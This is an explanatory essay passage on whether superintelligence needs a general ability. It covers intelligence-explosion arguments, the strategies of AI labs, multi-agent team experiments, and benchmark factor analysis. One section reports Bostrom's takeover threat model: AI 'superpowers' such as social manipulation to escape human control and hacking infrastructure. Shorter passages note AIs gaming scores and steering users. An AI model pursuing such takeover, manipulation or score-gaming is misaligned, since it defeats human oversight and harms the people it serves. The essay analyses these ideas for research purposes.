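For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do so faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the method to get geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same limit, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning lacks this limit, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Frontier models all come from machine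 learning, so the second premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

The third premise rests on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the humans who designed the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity lack support.

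These percentages also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a system's ability doubles with every generation, a scale that adds one point per doubling might give scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13, so the same progress appears as gains of 10%, 9% and 8%. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which the argument works, some rescaled version makes it fail. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

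### Where other domains enter the argument

So far the argument has treated intelligence as a single quantity. Many psychologists believe in a general factor behind human test scores, but others do not, and a factor that holds for people might not hold for machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, G and H:

1. G is *self-amplifying*. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and more G brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems with G.
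2. Large enough increases in G bring increases in H, some other capacity that people care about.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

In Good's version, intelligence is both G and H. If G is instead programming ability and H is medical skill, the first premise could be true and the second false. The result would be a series of ever better AI programmers that could not treat patients, which would still be narrow superhuman AI however much they improved. The argument for ASI therefore depends on the second premise, which claims that ability generalises across domains.

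Chalmers tries to make the second premise easy to satisfy. H does not have to rise as fast as G. If G grows 10% per generation and has to rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, H takes 73 generations to get there instead of 49. A weak link therefore only delays the explosion, though a ceiling on H would prevent it. The link also has to hold for only one type of AI, provided that people can build that type and it can build more of its own type.

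He also suggests an indirect link, in which G brings the ability to *create* systems with H. In his example, a better designer is not obviously happier, but it may be better at designing happy systems. Similarly, a brilliant programmer that knew no medicine might build a brilliant AI doctor.

This makes the premise much more plausible, but the programmer needs some way to tell good medicine from bad, and the doctor it designs needs something to learn from. AlphaFold's designers had a large record of known protein structures. Where no such record exists, skill at designing AI may not be enough, and progress will depend on how fast someone can gather evidence about the domain.

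Chalmers says it is an open question how strong these correlations are, but he suspects there will be enough of them to make an intelligence explosion interesting. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or the machines themselves may decide not to build successors.

### The evidence from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, has a conception of intelligence that builds generality in. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and arrives at this in three stages:

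- *Optimization* is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steered a chessboard towards positions it counted as wins, although Garry Kasparov was steering the other way.
- *Cross-domain* separates people from specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.
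- *Efficient* separates people from natural selection, which produced the bee and the beaver but needed far more time and computation than an engineer does.

The last condition distinguishes this definition from Legg and Hutter's measure, which leaves out computing resources. But a definition cannot show that cross-domain ability is one thing that can grow as a whole. A system might work across many domains only because it stores a thousand separate skills. Yudkowsky warns that his definition may not suit the debate about an intelligence explosion, and says it might be better to talk about the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity.

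The evidence that abilities in many domains can improve together comes mainly from human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. Bostrom describes the changes in brain size and organisation since the two lines separated as "relatively minor", and says they led to a great leap in cognitive ability. Humans went on to farm, prove theorems and fly to the Moon. Evolution cannot have selected our ancestors for skill at any of these, so whatever it did select for must have been useful far beyond the tasks that favoured it or, in Chalmers's terms, one change in G must have raised many Hs.

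Yudkowsky also concludes that steps up in intelligence did not get exponentially harder for evolution. If they had, evolution should have slowed down, but getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the usual fossil dates, it took somewhat less time, roughly 1.7 million years against 2.2 million. Yudkowsky calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", partly because years are a poor measure of how much work selection did.

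Not everyone accepts that brains caused humans' gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter for an online reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

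Bostrom lists the ability to accumulate culture among the results of the change in our brains. One participant in the group's discussion asked why this ability should be credited to general intelligence rather than to specific improvements in storing and communicating information. Another pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had brains like ours but lived much more like chimpanzees than like us. A third replied that Stone Age humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did, so something already made them far more adaptable.

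If culture made the difference, the evolutionary evidence for a single general ability is much weaker, though some remains because learning from other people is itself a very general skill. AI would have a large advantage in that skill, since operators can copy digital systems. Another problem with the evidence is that humans are a single case, and not a random one, because only a species whose brain changes had been this successful could ask why they were.

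### How one skill could supply the rest

Bostrom does not assume that an AI would be good at everything from the start. *Superintelligence 8* lists six "superpowers" that he thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world:

| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
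| Social manipulation | gaining support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | taking over hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the rest |

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area, so outperforming the best human hacker would not be enough.

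The first superpower is special because it can produce the others. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually comes to do most of the work of improving itself. If it is poor at persuasion, it can use its skill at AI research to give itself social skills, much as Chalmers's programmer builds a doctor. An AI with this one superpower could therefore start with very uneven abilities and still become an ASI.

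Money might similarly give an AI access to other abilities. A participant in the reading group imagined an AI that only traded shares and acquired a large part of the world's wealth. It could then hire people with the abilities it lacked. Another participant replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader gain that much wealth.

How quickly an AI can use one skill to gain another probably depends on feedback. An AI that works on algorithms can run an experiment on a computer and see the result, but one learning negotiation needs people to negotiate with, or at least good records of past negotiations. Social skill may still be one of the easier cases, because large collections of text contain plenty of persuasion. New physical technology would be harder, because laboratories and factories take time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom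 says too little about what intelligence is, and calls this the biggest problem with his book's argument. The objection matters here because whether research skill turns into social skill depends on what the two have in common.

### Hanson's case for many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one powerful insight could open so many fields. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008.

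Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, then gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. Six years later his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Its tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

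Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He did not think that Engelbart had missed some key idea. He takes the same view of minds in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he says that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. He also questions the scenario, described in a passage in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, in which a small team starts with tiny resources, finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI, and overtakes the world.

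Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not tight enough. The important factor, he argued, is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and better software did not improve its writers' brains. He later extended the point to all of history, arguing that farming, science and computers each helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons, as an AI could. During the debate, Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

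This is a good reply about the speed of the loop, but it mostly doesn't address Hanson's point about content. An AI could improve its own algorithms very quickly and still lack the many small facts a person needs to be good at tax law.

Language models have since provided some evidence for both views. One kind of network, trained mainly to predict text, became useful in many fields at once. This method is simpler and more general than one would expect if intelligence were mostly a collection of special tools. But the text came from millions of people, and it contains the kind of accumulated detail that Hanson had in mind. Someone who accepts his view can still expect ASI to come from the gradual work of a whole industry, with ability in each domain growing as people and machines add to what is known there.

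### Chollet's case that intelligence belongs to its surroundings

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a more sweeping objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, because much of what the brain does well depends on having hands, eyes and human parents. Children who grow up without human company may never learn to speak.

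Chollet also argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. No single person has designed a mind greater than their own. Civilisation might do it over generations, but improving one brain would not speed up its progress much. According to Chollet, many people with higher IQs than famous scientists have discovered nothing of note, because circumstances matter as well as ability.

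He partly relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, which has little bearing on real problems. His point about upbringing is much better, but upbringing cannot explain everything, because a rich culture helps only those able to absorb it. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned a good deal about life in a house but never said a word. A chimpanzee's vocal anatomy partly explains this, but no ape raised by humans has learned to read a textbook either.

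AI systems also do not have to start from nothing, since frontier models learn from much of what civilisation has written and use its software. Giving a weaker and a stronger model the same tools and documents would test Chollet's claim fairly directly. If most of the intelligence were in the surroundings, the two models should do about equally well. In practice, newer models often solve problems that older ones cannot, even with the same tools.

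The objection is still partly right. To speed up progress in every field, an AI has to add to the combined work of millions of people and their machines, which is much harder than being cleverer than one person. If it needs experiments, equipment or people's cooperation, it will have to wait for them as human researchers do.

### Deutsch's case that people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch attacks the argument from almost the opposite direction. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he accepts general intelligence and denies that anything could be more general than a person. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

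1. Any universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. People are "universal explainers". They can create new explanations, and nothing that can be explained is in principle beyond them.
3. Therefore, a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both by using computers.

The first premise is a standard result in the theory of computation, but the argument rests mainly on the second, which is a conjecture about people. Deutsch defends it by arguing that if a superior mind could understand some truth that we could not, even with unlimited time and equipment, the world would contain something like magic from our point of view. He sees no reason to believe that it does.

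If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's "quality" superintelligence could outperform people only through greater speed and memory. A speed superintelligence would still be possible, and it could meet most definitions of ASI, since they concern how well a system performs, not whether people could eventually follow it. For practical purposes, a machine that took an afternoon to complete a proof that would take a mathematician a thousand years would be superhuman at mathematics. Chalmers, who treats speed and intelligence as separate, likewise thinks that a limited rise in intelligence with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

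Being universal in principle also doesn't make a mind efficient. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a chess engine's search by hand, but would run out of time in a game against it. People differ enormously in what they discover. Deutsch can attribute this to their knowledge and interests rather than their brains, but a machine with better knowledge and interests could then be just as far ahead.

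Deutsch's view of generality supports the argument he rejects. If the ability to create explanations is all-or-nothing, a machine that acquired it could in principle understand medicine, law and physics without a separate breakthrough for each. It would count against him if a computer verified every step of a proof that mathematicians still could not explain after many years of trying, though he could reply that they needed more time.

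### Which premises evidence can test

Some steps in the argument are true by definition or by arithmetic, and the dispute is about the others.

| Premise | Kind | What evidence would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine better than people at all intellectual work is better at designing machines | conceptual | none needed |
| Enough proportionate gains add up to superintelligence | mathematical, once someone fixes the scale | none needed |
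| People can build a system better at AI design than they are | empirical | whether AI beats expert AI researchers at their own work, given the same computing power |
| Better designers build proportionately better designers | empirical | how much each generation of AI adds to the next when computing power and data stay the same |
| Skill at AI design brings skill in other domains | empirical | whether a model with extra training only in AI research also improves at medicine or law |
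| Skill at AI design brings the ability to build systems for other domains | empirical | whether an AI can build a strong system for a field with few existing records |
| Nothing stops the process | empirical, and partly political | whether developers or governments hold back, and whether chips or energy run short |

The fifth row is easy to misread because developers usually add data and training for many fields at once. New models therefore tend to improve in many fields together, which does not show that gains in one field caused gains in the others. A fair test would add training in only one field and measure skill in the rest. If skill elsewhere stayed flat, AI might still keep getting better at building AI, but it would have to build systems for medicine, law and negotiation separately, and each could improve only as fast as its field supplied something to learn from.

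## How research programmes for superintelligence treat generality

Organisations that want superintelligence disagree about how general their first system has to be. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence start with one general model or learner and expect it to become excellent in particular fields, while Microsoft aims at particular fields from the beginning. Other proposals would use many separate services, or a system that can answer any question but pursues no goals of its own.

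### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could get from AGI to ASI. Several could be under way at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

| Pathway | What changes | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | how much new ability extra scale brings, and whether it is broad or patchy |
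| New paradigms | researchers extend or replace today's methods, for example with models that keep learning after release | when breakthroughs will come, and what new obstacles they will bring |
| Agent collectives | many AGIs work together, under central direction or through markets | how abilities emerge in large groups, which researchers understand poorly |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research | whether progress explodes, fades quickly or does something in between |

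All four start from AGI, so they take breadth for granted and ask how to raise the level. Only scaling has a record that forecasters can extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, but nobody knows how much ability this would buy. If each step in ability took ten times as much computing power as the last, AI would advance by only one step a year.

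The collective pathway asks the least of each individual system. If models stopped improving at human level, developers could still run millions of them, and Genewein and colleagues think that large enough groups would probably be superhuman, at least in the quantity of work they could do. Their research agenda includes several questions about generality:

- Does more computing power make a system more intelligent in general, or only at certain classes of problem?
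- For which tasks can a group become more intelligent than each of its members?
- Does the same computing power achieve more in one larger model or in more copies of a smaller one?
- How can anyone test general ability above the human level?

### Starting from a general model or learner

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes AGI the company's goal, and in January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI to superintelligence. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) still describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It adds that keeping AI steerable and accountable may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". In practice, OpenAI trains a general model and runs many copies of it. Altman has set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, so the plan includes recursive improvement.

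A general model spreads the cost of development over every field. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that developers know how to score, and mathematics and code are much easier to score than fields such as management. OpenAI's models could therefore become superhuman at mathematics and code while remaining far from ASI.

Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to sell nothing before building it, so that commercial pressure would not distract the company. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever has since described the target as a system that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all. The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check how general its systems are, and the company learns nothing from customers who use them for unexpected purposes. Sutskever has acknowledged the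 value of letting the world see powerful AI before the final version.

Meta's stated aim is "personal superintelligence", which Mark Zuckerberg described in a letter of July 2025 as an AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted it with a centrally directed superintelligence that would automate all valuable work. The two differ in who controls the system, but the personal version would need to be just as general, since an assistant for billions of people has to cope with whatever they want. The letter sets no capability threshold, so a very good assistant that fell well short of ASI could also be called personal superintelligence.

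The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton, who named the "bitter lesson", treat generality as a property of the learning method. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is running out of useful human data and should learn mainly from its own actions and their results. They cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. For everyday goals, they want rewards based on measurements of the world. An agent helping someone get fitter, for example, might learn from that person's heart rate, sleep and step count.

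If this worked, the same learner could learn a new field without a large collection of human examples. But feedback would still come more slowly in some fields than in others, and a measurement such as a step count is only a rough guide to health. Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this difficulty the "evaluation problem", in which an AI under strong pressure to raise a score may do so in ways nobody wanted.

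### Doing without one general agent

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a different route, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
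2. Research and development consists of tasks.
3. AI can increasingly automate human tasks, including these.
4. Automated development therefore improves the technology that does the developing.
5. This leads to services for every task people want done, including the task of developing new services.

In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), no single service has to be general because the whole collection can produce a new service when someone needs one. In the slides' words, the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI". Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has a similar structure. Drexler allows for agents, but he treats them as one "class of service-providing products", according to EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, and denies that progress depends on them.

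Coordinating the services might recreate the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Suppose a company connects a planning service to others that write software, buy supplies and negotiate contracts, and lets the planner decide what each does next. The combined system can pursue long-term goals in many fields, even though each service has a bounded task. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that markets of AI services could produce "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose goals differ from those of their members.

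Somebody has to choose to connect the services in this way, as Drexler can point out, but many customers would pay for it, because a system that runs a business unsupervised is worth more to its owner than a set of tools that needs a manager. Language models have also weakened the economic case for separate services, since one model can translate, write code and summarise contracts without being developed separately for each task.

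In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as tending towards specific domains, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He argued that a system with a limited purpose is easier to control than an unlimited and highly autonomous one. Even if its developer called it superintelligence, a system that was superhuman only at medicine would be narrow superhuman AI.

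It is unclear how narrow a medical system can be. A doctor has to understand a patient's vague description, notice that a detail does not fit and weigh a treatment against the patient's other plans. Microsoft's diagnostic system directs a general language model. Its narrowness comes from how people use the model, and someone could remove that limit without further training.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a general AI without goals, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Its training would reward good explanations and predictions rather than success at changing the world. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and developers could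 use it to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

A system that only answers questions can still change the world through its answers. Genewein and colleagues argue that a question-answering system in continuing contact with people is an agent whose actions consist of text. If its training rewards accurate predictions over time, it has an incentive to make the future more predictable, for instance by steering its users towards easier questions. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested scoring the system only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gains nothing by influencing the reader. This addresses the system's incentives, but users could still keep asking what to do next and carry out each answer automatically.

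In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre advises against combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and an ordinary chatbot is general but does little unless asked. Aguirre would allow systems like these and promote "Tool AI", which Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at human-competitive level and guaranteed control. He would enforce the limit on combining all three properties through strict legal liability and caps on computing power.

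This proposal is more permissive than a ban on general AI and easier to explain than most rules about capability. But a programmer can easily add autonomy to a chatbot, turning it into an agent with a short program that feeds the model's output back to it and lets it use a computer. Several permitted systems working together could also have all three properties. A rule of this kind would have to cover groups of systems, so it matters how capable such groups can become.

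### How a group could outdo its members

The simplest advantage of a group is that its members can work at the same time. Suppose a share p of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speed-up with s workers:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If only half of a job can be done in parallel, adding workers can at most double the speed. If 95% can be, the limit is twenty times, so 10,000 agents would be hardly faster than a few hundred. For 10,000 agents to work 5,000 times as fast as one, 99.99% of the job would have to be parallel.

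Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. Teams gained most when eighteen subtasks were independent, and almost nothing when sixteen were interdependent. Even on the most parallel jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash tended to fall below Amdahl's limit. They fell short even though the researchers had divided up the work in advance, so the agents did not have to agree on who would do what.

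Amdahl's law concerns finishing the same job sooner, but a group can also succeed where one agent would fail, because it can make more attempts. If a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly find it, if someone can recognise a correct proof. Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, though, because the copies tend to try the same approaches and make the same mistakes.

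Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with an effective team size, the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence as the real team:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents count as 1.9, and a million count as slightly less than 2.

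The researchers tested teams of up to thirty agents, most of them small open models. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty agents that debated one another produced no more variety in their answers than one agent. On mathematical word problems, the effective team size, which measures this variety, was about 1.8 with debate and about 6 when agents only rechecked their own work. The variety includes different wrong answers, so it does not translate directly into accuracy. Still, rechecking accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing models from different families got past the ceiling on effective team size.

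Human groups also gain from specialisation, because a surgeon and an anaesthetist know different things. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, since the members may be one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from parallel work. Developers could train real specialists, but the group would then cover only the fields its members were trained in. AI groups may be easier to manage than human ones, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management.

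### What experiments on teams have found

Coordination also uses effort that agents could have spent on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. A single agent had the same tools and total computing budget as a team, so a team could not do better just by thinking for longer. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

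| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team gave one member the recipe and another the job of checking an inventory that everyone could already see. Teams whose members never communicated did worst, 70% below a single agent.

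Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The exact figure is shaky because the effect behind it becomes statistically uncertain once the analysis allows for the small number of benchmarks. The more important limitation for ASI is that the experiment tested dividing a fixed amount of computing power among several agents, whereas a company that adds agents usually intends to spend more. The largest teams had nine agents.

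Later studies also found that extra agents can make a team less effective or less efficient. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams generally did better, but three agents outperformed five with one Qwen model, and teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents overtook teams of seven after about five tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, teams used to build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

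Better organisation can recover some of the loss. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), parallel systems often run slower than a single agent, partly because each worker has to rediscover information the coordinator already had, and the results then have to be reconciled. SquidAgent gives every worker a copy of the coordinator's session and sets shared conventions before the work starts. It runs a stage in parallel only when it predicts that this will be more efficient than doing the work in order. It finished tasks 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

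Such results do not show what happens with thousands of agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula that relates the performance of AI research agents to their number and running time, and the fit is close. But the formula assumes that an unlimited number of agents would achieve a perfect score, so it cannot be evidence that they would.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger group to find its proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit. OpenAI gives the size of the successful group as about 10,000 agents and the time as about 88 hours:

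10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 agent-years of running time.

The total is approximate because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. It is also not equivalent to 100 years of expert work. An agent can write much faster than a mathematician and can run without breaks, but it may spend days on an idea that another copy has already abandoned.

The run combined parallel search with human direction. OpenAI first set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. This took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the later total. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved more agents to it and gave them the Euler result. They had some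 groups try to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others try to disprove it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The agents communicated little for such a large group. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about 270 each. They would have sent nearly 100 million if every agent had written separately to every other once. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or some 48,000 for each message, so most of their effort apparently went into their own work. Working this way is one way to avoid the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured.

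The run was expensive, but a large company could easily afford it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price, though the internal model may have cost more or less to run.

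How much the agents discovered independently is in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

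The result is strong evidence that a directed group of AI agents can solve a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. It is weaker evidence that the group was more intelligent than its members, because the model was new and much more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI has not reported what 100 agents, or a single agent, would have achieved with the same 130 billion tokens.

Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can check it. Here, GPT-6 Astra checked the proof by translating it into the formal language Lean, which took a further 17 hours. The failed attempts cost only money. A group of agents drafting a trade agreement would have no such check, and one agent's plausible mistake could end up in the final text.

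## Whether one general ability explains AI benchmark scores

If a single ability lay behind AI performance in every domain, improving it would produce gains in all of them at once. Benchmark scores suggest that AI has such an ability, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. People's test scores show the same pattern, and psychologists have argued about its cause for more than a century.

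### How one factor comes out of many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. Later researchers found the same pattern with many kinds of test and in many populations. They call it the *positive manifold*, in which every test correlates positively with every other. (Two tests have a correlation of 1 if their scores rise exactly in step, and 0 if there is no tendency to rise or fall together.) Spearman proposed that a single variable, *g*, or general intelligence, explained the pattern.

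Factor analysis is a way of looking for such variables. The simplest version treats each score as

score = loading × g + remainder

The loading measures how closely the test follows g, and the remainder covers luck and any skill specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Researchers start from the correlations and look for loadings that would reproduce them. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, or spread between test-takers.

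The size of the first component follows from the correlations. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r, and that each has a variance of 1:

1. The total variance is k.
2. The sum of the scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test adds 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds r.
3. The squares of a component's weights must add up to 1, so the first component is this sum divided by √k. Its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r.
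4. Its share of the total is therefore (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

As the number of tests grows, the share approaches r. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the typical share for human tests. For ten tests, that corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56.

AI scores are more closely related. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73. If every pair had that correlation, the first component would explain

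(1 + 16 × 0.73)/17 = 12.68/17, or about 75% of the variance.

Using the median this way is an approximation, because the correlations differ from pair to pair, are based on models' ranks rather than their scores, and each cover only the models that took both tests, which may be as few as five. The formula works well where it can be checked directly. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The mean correlation was 0.79, from which the formula predicts that the first component explains 81% of the variance. It explained 79%.

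### What the AI studies found

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. They found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 59% of the variance even for Humanity's Last Exam.

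They used *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same shape, which helps avoid mistaking noise for a factor but can miss real factors in small samples. In Zhu's data, a second factor would have had to explain about 13% of the total variance to be kept. Zhu also notes that earlier studies found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, and that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data. A one-factor result therefore means that there is one large factor, and there may be smaller ones.

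Epoch AI also sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (Epoch AI's methods note reverses these figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

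### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken the same tests. Developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to put them all on one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

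predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If the difficulty D is 2 and the slope α is 4, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score 12%, and one with 2.5 should score 88%.

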